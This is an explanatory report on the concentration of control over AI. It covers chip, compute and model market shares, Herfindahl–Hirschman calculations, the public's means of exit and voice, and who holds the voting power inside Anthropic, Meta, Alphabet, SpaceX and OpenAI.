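# Control of AI by a few firms, models or individuals, and the public's say in where the technology goes

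## What it means for a few to control AI, and for the public to have a say

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most people affected by those systems have no say in how they work. Some of the companies' executives say this troubles them. On 23 August 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a few companies or people controlled AI and everyone else lost their say in how it changes the world. He said people should "deeply control the future". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, interpreted this to mean that society's choices should steer the technology, whatever direction some companies might prefer.

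Altman's own company, OpenAI, is one of the few. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of a later interview. OpenAI has released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, but it keeps its strongest models closed, so outsiders can use them only on terms OpenAI sets.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had voiced similar unease six months earlier. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental*, quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Amodei saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading companies that may soon power much of the economy. In an essay that January, he had warned of personal fortunes in the trillions and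 the political influence they would buy. He and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the pledge does not change who makes decisions about Anthropic's models.

Altman and Amodei differ over where the danger comes from. Altman told Senra that people frightened of losing control of AI would trade away liberty for safety, and so bring about the concentration of control he fears. Wheatley thinks Altman almost certainly meant Amodei. In October Altman went further and called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and distribute its benefits. OpenAI is also based in San Francisco. Remarks like these are good evidence that the worry has spread well beyond the industry's critics, but they don't reliably show how concentrated control is, because the two men compete in the market they are describing.

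### Power, control and access

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Drawing on Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Control of AI is the narrower ability to decide how an AI system is built, what it does and who may use it.

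Control of AI can exist without much power, and vice versa. A start-up with a model that nobody uses has complete control of it but hardly any power. The United States government trains none of the leading commercial models, yet its export controls determine which countries and companies can buy the most advanced chips, as Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* points out. Control matters because it can be turned into several kinds of power. Stead and Hobbs list political, economic and military power, and power over what people know and believe. Power concentration is a rise in the share of power that one actor or a small group holds. In the extreme case, most people have lost their power and can no longer challenge or remove whoever has it.

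Access to AI is different from control over it, but public statements often shift between the two. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a handful of companies hold power over superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with one in which people hold it in a decentralised way. He writes that OpenAI aims to put general AI into as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* notes that a third option is missing, a market of many competing providers. Without it, OpenAI could supply everyone, stay at the centre and still describe the result as decentralised.

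That objection seems right. A billion people with ChatGPT accounts can use the model, but OpenAI still decides what it refuses to do and what it costs. A company can also withdraw the access it has granted, and Altman himself can imagine periods when OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He does address control in the same post, where he says that democratic processes, and not the laboratories alone, should settle key decisions about AI. He does not say which decisions he means or what process would settle them. The Decoder adds that AI laboratories are putting millions into lobbying through Super PACs, the American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

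### Few firms, few models, few individuals

Altman has given different accounts of who he fears could control AI. In April 2026 it was a handful of companies. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* of "a few companies, governments, or individuals". Politis reported in July that he feared a single company. In August he named companies, models or individuals, according to a paraphrase that 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026) took from Business Insider. By November it was "one person or company or country", in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*.

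These are different situations, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

A few firms can dominate a market even when there are many AI models and no small group of people is in charge. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Its chips run thousands of different AI models, and no founder or family controls its shareholder votes.

Many firms can rely on a few models. Suppose ten thousand employers each downloaded gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's two open-weight models, and used it to sort job applications. Each employer would make its own decisions on its own machines, and OpenAI could not switch off any of the copies. An applicant whom the model unfairly marked down would still tend to get the same answer from every employer. Researchers call it a monoculture when many separate decisions depend on the same model or on very similar ones.

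A few individuals can also control many firms. Under the Standard Oil trust agreement of 1882, nine trustees held the shares of some forty legally separate oil companies. One group of shareholders could control forty AI developers in the same way, even if each developer had its own model.

If a competition authority split a dominant AI company into five, each with a copy of the same model, there would be more firms, but the monoculture would remain. A law that capped any one shareholder's votes would not help that job applicant either.

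### The supply chain, and what each stage settles

Five stages lie between raw silicon and the box a user types into, and somebody makes decisions for the user at each one.

**Chip design.** Modern AI runs on specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing them, and Stead and Hobbs put its share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. A chip's design determines how much computing a given amount of money and electricity can provide, which affects the price of every service that depends on it. The design also determines which software runs well, and developers who have written software for one maker's chips find it harder to switch to another's.

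**Chip manufacture.** Nvidia has no factories for its advanced chips and relies on TSMC to make them. TSMC decides how much capacity to build and whose orders to fill first, which limits how many AI chips are made each year and which companies get them. Users experience these limits as queues, usage caps or higher subscription prices. Governments also restrict who gets chips, using export controls to stop finished chips from reaching certain buyers.

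**Data centres.** The chips go into very large buildings that supply compute, the computing capacity companies use to train and run AI. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Owners of data centres decide who may rent capacity, at what price and under what conditions, and a small developer they turn away may have nothing to offer the public. Large companies also have to choose how to use scarce compute. According to 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the Senra interview, Altman said that OpenAI had given up some decent products to put its compute and staff into general office work, scientific discovery and infrastructure. People who would have liked those products had no say in that decision.

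**Models.** A developer trains a model on a large amount of text and other data, then trains it further to answer in some ways and to refuse in others. Through this further training, the developer decides what users can get help with, which opinions the model treats as open questions, and how it handles a request about suicide or an election. The developer also decides whether to release the model to the public. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), after it failed the company's internal alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The decision was the company's alone, though it may well have been right.

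Most people use AI only through finished products, such as chatbots, search engines, programming tools and customer-service lines. The company that sells the product chooses the underlying model, the price and the age limit, and decides how long to keep users' conversations.

Switching to a different AI product may change nothing at the earlier stages. Someone who switches AI writing assistants can easily end up with the same model under a different logo. Even if the model differs, it may run in the same company's data centre on chips from the same factory. Some companies also operate at several stages. Google designs AI chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. Altman lists "vertically integrating" among the OpenAI decisions that look odd from outside, and defends it as a way to lower costs.

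### How people outside the firms can influence them

The usual vocabulary comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's book about how companies and other organisations find out that they are getting worse. Customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, and managers then see revenue fall. Or they can stay and try to change things by complaint, protest or vote, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort and no coordination, but a company can't learn from a cancelled subscription alone what the customer disliked. Voice gives managers that information but takes more time and effort. Managers have more reason to listen when the person complaining could plausibly leave. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people complaining for a while before they go.

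Exit therefore depends on having an alternative. Without one, leaving means doing without AI, which becomes hard once employers, schools and public offices have built their routines around it. Stead and Hobbs call this technological dependency. Even a market with several sellers may not help if they all share the same fault. Hirschman observed that dissatisfied customers may then circulate among the firms, each gaining customers as fast as it loses them, so that no firm loses enough revenue to be forced to change. If every leading chatbot kept users' conversations for years, a user who cared about privacy could switch every month to no effect.

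A partial alternative can even make matters worse, as Hirschman argued using the example of the Nigerian railway. Its most demanding customers could switch to lorries, and the state covered the losses, so the railway lost its most effective critics without suffering financially. Something similar could happen with open-weight models. Programmers and well-staffed companies are best able to download and run one, and they would also be best placed to put pressure on a closed provider if they stayed.

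A citizen who has never used a chatbot cannot pressure its maker by quitting, but can still vote for a legislature that regulates it. OpenAI concedes in its principles for national security partnerships that it "is not elected". It also warns there that powerful AI in the hands of any government "risks concentrating power", so a state strong enough to restrain the companies could also gain too much power itself.

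It is hard to tell from press coverage how far the companies would accept such restraint. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* attributes to Altman the view that governments should not regulate AI, but this does not fit what he has written and said elsewhere. Altman and Pachocki ask for public oversight and for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development. According to 虎嗅网, Altman proposed licences for the strongest models to the US Congress in 2023, and in October 2026 he still supported limits and testing for frontier models but opposed licences for models a generation or two behind them.

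People who work for an AI company have a form of influence that customers lack, because the company cannot easily run without its workers. They can refuse a task, or resign and take their skills to a competitor. Shareholders can vote on directors and resolutions, though people with more money can buy more shares and so more votes, and in some firms the founders' shares carry extra votes.

Stead and Hobbs argue that most of these channels depend on rulers and company heads needing other people's labour, spending, military service and cooperation. This need has given ordinary people a stake in the institutions around them. AI that does the work, staffs the offices and enforces the rules would reduce that need, and people's influence with it. They describe what would follow if automation went far enough, but leave open how far it has gone.

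### Which evidence answers which question

Market data can show what share of the world's chips, compute and usage a few firms hold, but not who makes the decisions in those firms. Finding that out requires reading company charters and share registers, which set out who can outvote or dismiss whom. Economic theory can help assess whether the number of suppliers is likely to stay small and when consumers' spending can steer what firms build, though the reliability of its answers depends on its assumptions. Political theory examines how control of AI might grow into power that nobody can contest.

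Experiments can test how people's choices and opinions change when many of them rely on the same model. Case reports show that firms, owners and governments have changed what AI systems said or who could use them, and that users or employees have sometimes forced a company to change course. These reports are poor evidence of how often such things happen, because the press can only report cases that somebody noticed.

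Surveys record what people say they want. Trials of public input show whether ordinary people can write usable rules for a model, and whether the company then adopts them. The public's say depends most on whether such input is binding, meaning that the decision-maker has committed in advance to follow it. Precedents from other industries are the best guide to what makes a company keep such a commitment once it becomes expensive.

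## How much of AI a few firms hold: data on chips, computing, models and users

Chip supply is the most concentrated stage of the AI supply chain and the easiest to measure, because most of the sellers are listed companies that publish their revenue. Estimating who owns the chips takes more guesswork, and estimating who uses them takes even more. There is little data on AI users beyond each company's own count.

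### Chips

Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on what is measured. Stead and Hobbs's 83% is a share of the money spent in early 2026. Nvidia's share of computing capacity is lower, at over 60% of all capacity sold since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University. For the last quarter of 2025 alone, Voronoi's *Ranked*, part of a series sponsored by the company Terzo, puts Nvidia at 65.5% and Google at about 22%, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei well behind. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia 91%, but it counts the chips that researchers name in their papers, which is a poor guide to what data centres use. Air Street also invests in AI companies.

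Estimates of Nvidia's share differ partly because Google and Amazon kept the AI chips they designed in their own data centres in 2025. A start-up could rent time on a Google chip but could not buy one. Nvidia's share rises to 89% if those two companies are left out of Voronoi's count.

Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's rival AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron lead in the fast memory that these chips need. TSMC has started production in the United States, which makes supply less vulnerable to an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan but doesn't add a second manufacturer.

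### Who owns the computing capacity

Most of the chips end up with five American hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google alone had about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

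These numbers don't fit Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Meta owned about a tenth, so on Epoch AI's figures the other four hyperscalers together had at most 61%. Epoch AI has also stated its estimate for all five as "about two-thirds".

Companies rarely say how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates their holdings from the sellers' accounts. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia sold, using revenue and average prices. Nvidia also discloses that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates. It then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, for instance, Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, during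 an AI building boom. Epoch thought that implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and Huawei's to China. It runs the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs and reports the median and the range that covers 90% of the results.

The method is sensible, but it depends on an outsider's judgement at almost every step. The 71% figure seems more reliable than the eight-point rise, because the older figures are based on weaker evidence. The rise may also have paused. Nvidia reported that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers.

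### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear in a ranking of firms by the compute they own, because they rent nearly all the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. But OpenAI ranks first by compute used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by five leading developers at the end of December 2025. The last two columns of the table show each developer's share of the five-firm total, calculated from Epoch's medians, and the square of that share.

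| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

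The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains why some ranges are wider than others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That figure comes from a competitor and is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Google and Meta own plenty of compute, but neither discloses how much goes to its frontier laboratory and how much to ranking adverts and videos.

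Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest goes to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, science and other uses. These shares could change quickly, because OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing at that pace from a joint share of 20%, they would reach 40% in two and a half years. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, and chip factories may not be able to support that growth.

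Owning chips gives a firm a different kind of control from renting them. A tenant decides what to run on the chips while the contract lasts, and the owner decides whether to renew it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from this since the two firms renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

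### Models and users

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), by Stanford HAI's count, and universities on their own made one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together more than two-fifths of the list. Epoch selects the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts, so the list doesn't include every model. A small experimental model also counts the same as one with a billion users.

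The number of models a country produces only loosely follows its share of computing power. China has around a twentieth of the world's chips, but its developers made 30 of the 95 models on the list, compared with 50 for the United States. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and 45 were available only through an API, a connection to the developer's servers.

The data on users are poorer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI serves around one billion people, while the figure in the Chinese press digest is 1.2 billion a week. Neither figure can be converted into a market share, because someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Gemini at work counts as a user for both companies, and Google shows AI answers to people who only meant to search the web.

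Revenue is a better guide to business use, since businesses mostly pay. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI reports. By August it had passed $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 roughly a fifth to a quarter of what customers paid to use Anthropic's models came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hyperscalers thus often sell a developer's models as well as rent it computing power.

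### Whether this counts as concentrated

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If a merger in such a market would add more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it would harm competition. The FTC's chairman announced that the guidelines remain in effect under the Trump administration.

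The squares in the table add up to about 2,220, comfortably over the line. It's tempting to stop there, but any market of five firms would have crossed it. Even if all five had exactly 20%, the index would be 5 × 20², or 2,000. So the wide ranges in Epoch's estimates hardly matter for the verdict. Counting only five firms settled it in advance. (Before 2023 the line stood at 2,500, and the same five would have passed as moderately concentrated.)

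Suppose that the five hold 40% of a wider market and that a great many tiny users hold the rest. Each share shrinks to 0.4 of its former size and each square to 0.16, so the index falls to 0.16 × 2,220, or about 355. By the agencies' standard, that market is not concentrated. The 40% is only an illustration, but it is close to what the available estimates imply. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI roughly estimated for the world's operating stock at the time. The assumption of tiny users is less realistic, because other divisions of Google and Meta use a good deal of what remains.

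The choice of market also affects how the agencies would treat a merger. If Meta and SpaceX combined their laboratories, the index for the five would rise by 2 × 16.3 × 10.0, or about 326 points, and the agencies would presume harm. In the wider market, the same deal would add about 52 points to an index far below 1,800, and the agencies would not presume harm.

How concentrated the market looks therefore depends on where its boundary is drawn, which depends on who is buying. The agencies draw the boundary by asking whether a firm that controlled everything inside it could profitably raise prices, or whether customers would go elsewhere. For a bank that needs the best coding model, the chips that rank videos on Instagram are irrelevant, and there may be fewer than five suppliers. Someone who wants letters summarised could use any of dozens of models. These developers use compute as an input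 rather than selling it to the public, so an index of compute is only a proxy for an index of sales.

Ownership of compute falls in between, with at least 1,150 points, which is moderately concentrated on the agencies' scale. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points. The other four hyperscalers together hold 46% and add at least 529 points, the total if their shares are equal.

The boundary matters much less for AI chips. Any firm with more than about 42% of a market puts the index above 1,800 by itself, and Nvidia's share is larger than that on every measure quoted above. Voronoi's shipment figures give an index of about 4,800.

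### How far ahead the leaders are

The best argument against tight concentration in AI models is that other developers, especially makers of open-weight models, keep catching up with the leaders. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open model's score on an index of ability, finding the first closed model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases.

From January to May 2026, open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap in points was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the lag as slightly wider than the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a lag of 3.4 months in June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored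 51, level with the slightly older GPT-5.4, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. When the leading models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability.

The newest estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier each cover a single skill, and they show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In August the British government's AI institute had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Because the tests differ, the longer lags are weak evidence that the gap is widening. All of these figures also compare only released models. Developers hold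 some models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so open-weight models are probably further behind what the leading laboratories have internally.

Whether a half-year lag matters depends on the task. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that startled the industry in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's commercial success. This is the strongest evidence that the leading firms' customers have alternatives.

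A model as large as Kimi K3 is harder to run than to download. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and running the model takes further memory. Most organisations would have to rent those chips, quite possibly from a hyperscaler.

An H100 chip rented for a year cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30%, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it three- to fourfold, which favours whoever already has chips. Model prices vary widely. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor and therefore not neutral about which AI businesses will prosper, reported that in July 2026 the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than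 GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less.

The lead has also changed hands often. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it in December, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that in March. Most of these margins are smaller than the error bars. No single company had a secure lead, which offers some reassurance to customers worried about a monopoly, but less to people worried about control by a few firms, since the lead only passed between Google and OpenAI.

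New developers still enter the field. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released a large open-weight model in July 2026, one day before Moonshot of China released Kimi K3. The most striking recent entrant is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which had over 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But counting entrants can mislead, because SpaceX now owns xAI and rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

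### What a share leaves out

Google holds a quarter of the world's compute, but that figure doesn't show whether two founders or millions of small shareholders control the company. Worldwide shares also hide local differences. Nvidia leads almost everywhere, but in China Huawei overtook it during 2025 as the main source of AI computing power, after tighter American export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales, as Epoch AI notes.

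A firm's share also doesn't measure how easily its customers could leave. A chatbot with half the market might lose it within a year if people can switch in a minute. A hospital that has built its records system around one model would find it hard to leave even a small supplier. AI developers can have the same difficulty leaving their own suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by electrical power, at the end of 2025. To move that work to another cloud provider, Anthropic would have to adapt its software to different chips and find a provider with enough of them to spare.

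## Who has the final vote inside the leading firms: charters and share registers

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, and whoever can elect and replace the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, legally controls that compute. Two documents show who those people are: the company's charter, which sets out what the holders of each class of share may decide, and its share register, which records how many shares each holder has. Usually shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and changing the charter requires the agreement of both board and shareholders. Many technology founders have sold most of their company but kept control through supervoting shares, which carry more votes than their economic stake alone would give.

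Charters show only formal rights. An outsider can use them to work out who would win if a dispute came to a vote, but most disputes inside a company never do, and suppliers, lenders and staff may have influence without votes.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of stock.

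| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can decide | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, together at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a private company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
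| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish a list of its military customers. If four of the seven founders oppose the idea, Founder LLC casts its entire 50.1% of the vote against it, and the proposal fails even if every other shareholder supports it.

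If three founders are for the proposal, three are against and one won't choose, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportion as the Class A holders, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, they contribute 29.9 points of support and Founder LLC adds 30.1, so the proposal passes with 60%. Class A holders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders can't. Such deadlocks may be rare, since the seven have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020.

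The founders can outvote everyone else while owning very little of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Any four founders together therefore own less than 6% of Anthropic. A founder can give away 98% of their Class A shares and still keep a say over Class F. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

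Dario Amodei has further votes of his own because two charities have given him irrevocable authority to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These votes make no difference while a majority of the founders agree, but they would count in a deadlock.

A founder leaves the LLC by quitting the company, dying or selling too many shares, and the others can remove one "for cause". Class F ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the LLC. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can decide its vote, so two of three founders could eventually control the general vote. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story based on an early copy of the filing, also counts the founders' successors, which would let the arrangement outlast the founders. When Class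 F ends, the directors will move to staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors

The founders' majority elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, hold two of those seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, and only the trust can ordinarily remove them. Since a board can normally dismiss the chief executive, the trust's four directors could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei even if all seven founders objected.

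The trustees choose directors and give advice. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). It's also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would have to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement of that kind in the prospectus.

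The trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the charter in force that October, shortly before the listing. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The trust had no working majority during those months, because there were three other directors alongside its three appointees and Amodei could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

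Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though the founders helped choose the first ones. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its S-1. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

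Critics spent years trying to work out who could overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's early descriptions suggested that stockholders could override or abolish it, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of an older charter, found more reassuring terms. Under that charter, changing the trust's powers required a special stockholder vote and the support of at least 75% of the board. With three of five seats, the trust's directors could have blocked the change.

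The charter that loops read had no override either. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement with the prospectus a few weeks later. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E voting stock, Rijo reports, so those who leave for a rival in protest lose their say in such a conflict.

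If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but much less so against the people who run Anthropic. Trustees who wanted to replace Amodei over the founders' objections would need many employees to side with them, or at least to stay neutral.

The charter that loops describes gave the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a highly capable model to someone else, but the trust would have to rely on its directors to vote a step down. Press accounts sometimes describe the trust as more powerful than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the trust can block major decisions.

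Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry almost no votes. Their influence comes through contracts. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of rent for equipment. Anthropic's executives would have good reason to listen to the companies that provide its chips and much of its money, even though those companies can't vote them out.

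### Founders with most of the votes: SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Three other leading developers belong to companies in which one or two people can win any ordinary shareholder vote. The table compares them with Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can change the rules | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
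| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors, the founders three | The board | The board and the founders together; the founders and employees can overrule the trust | Decide general votes if the founders deadlock |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | In effect, only Musk | Musk, through a board he elects | Vote, but never win against Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | In effect, only Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through a board he elects | Vote, but never win against Zuckerberg |
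| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Page and Brin, through the board | Win only if Page and Brin disagree |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | The board and the foundation, within promises to two states | Elect no directors |
| Alibaba | Shareholders, but a group of senior managers nominates most candidates | The board | Shareholders, with 95% of votes cast to change the managers' nomination rights | Reject a nominee |
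| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang | Liang | Little, as Liang owns most of the company |

According to press reports, Musk held 82.4% of the votes when SpaceX listed in 2026, enough to pass even a motion that needs a three-quarters majority. SpaceX's directors have the usual duties to the company and its shareholders, but any director who tried to dismiss Musk could expect to lose their seat. Anthropic's arrangement spreads power slightly more widely, since Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him.

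Meta and Alphabet each have a class of shares with ten votes per share. If one person owns all of a company's ten-vote shares and every other share has one vote, that person needs just over 9% of the company for a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg owned roughly 13% of Meta in 2025 and had about 61% of the votes. Meta's other shareholders can propose ending the arrangement each year, but he can vote the proposal down.

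Alphabet's two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half of the votes, though neither has a majority alone. They gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but kept their shares. Alphabet also issues a third class of shares with no votes, which lets it pay staff and buy other companies without weakening the founders' control. Together, Page and Brin could replace the board that employs the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

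### OpenAI's foundation and the crisis of November 2023

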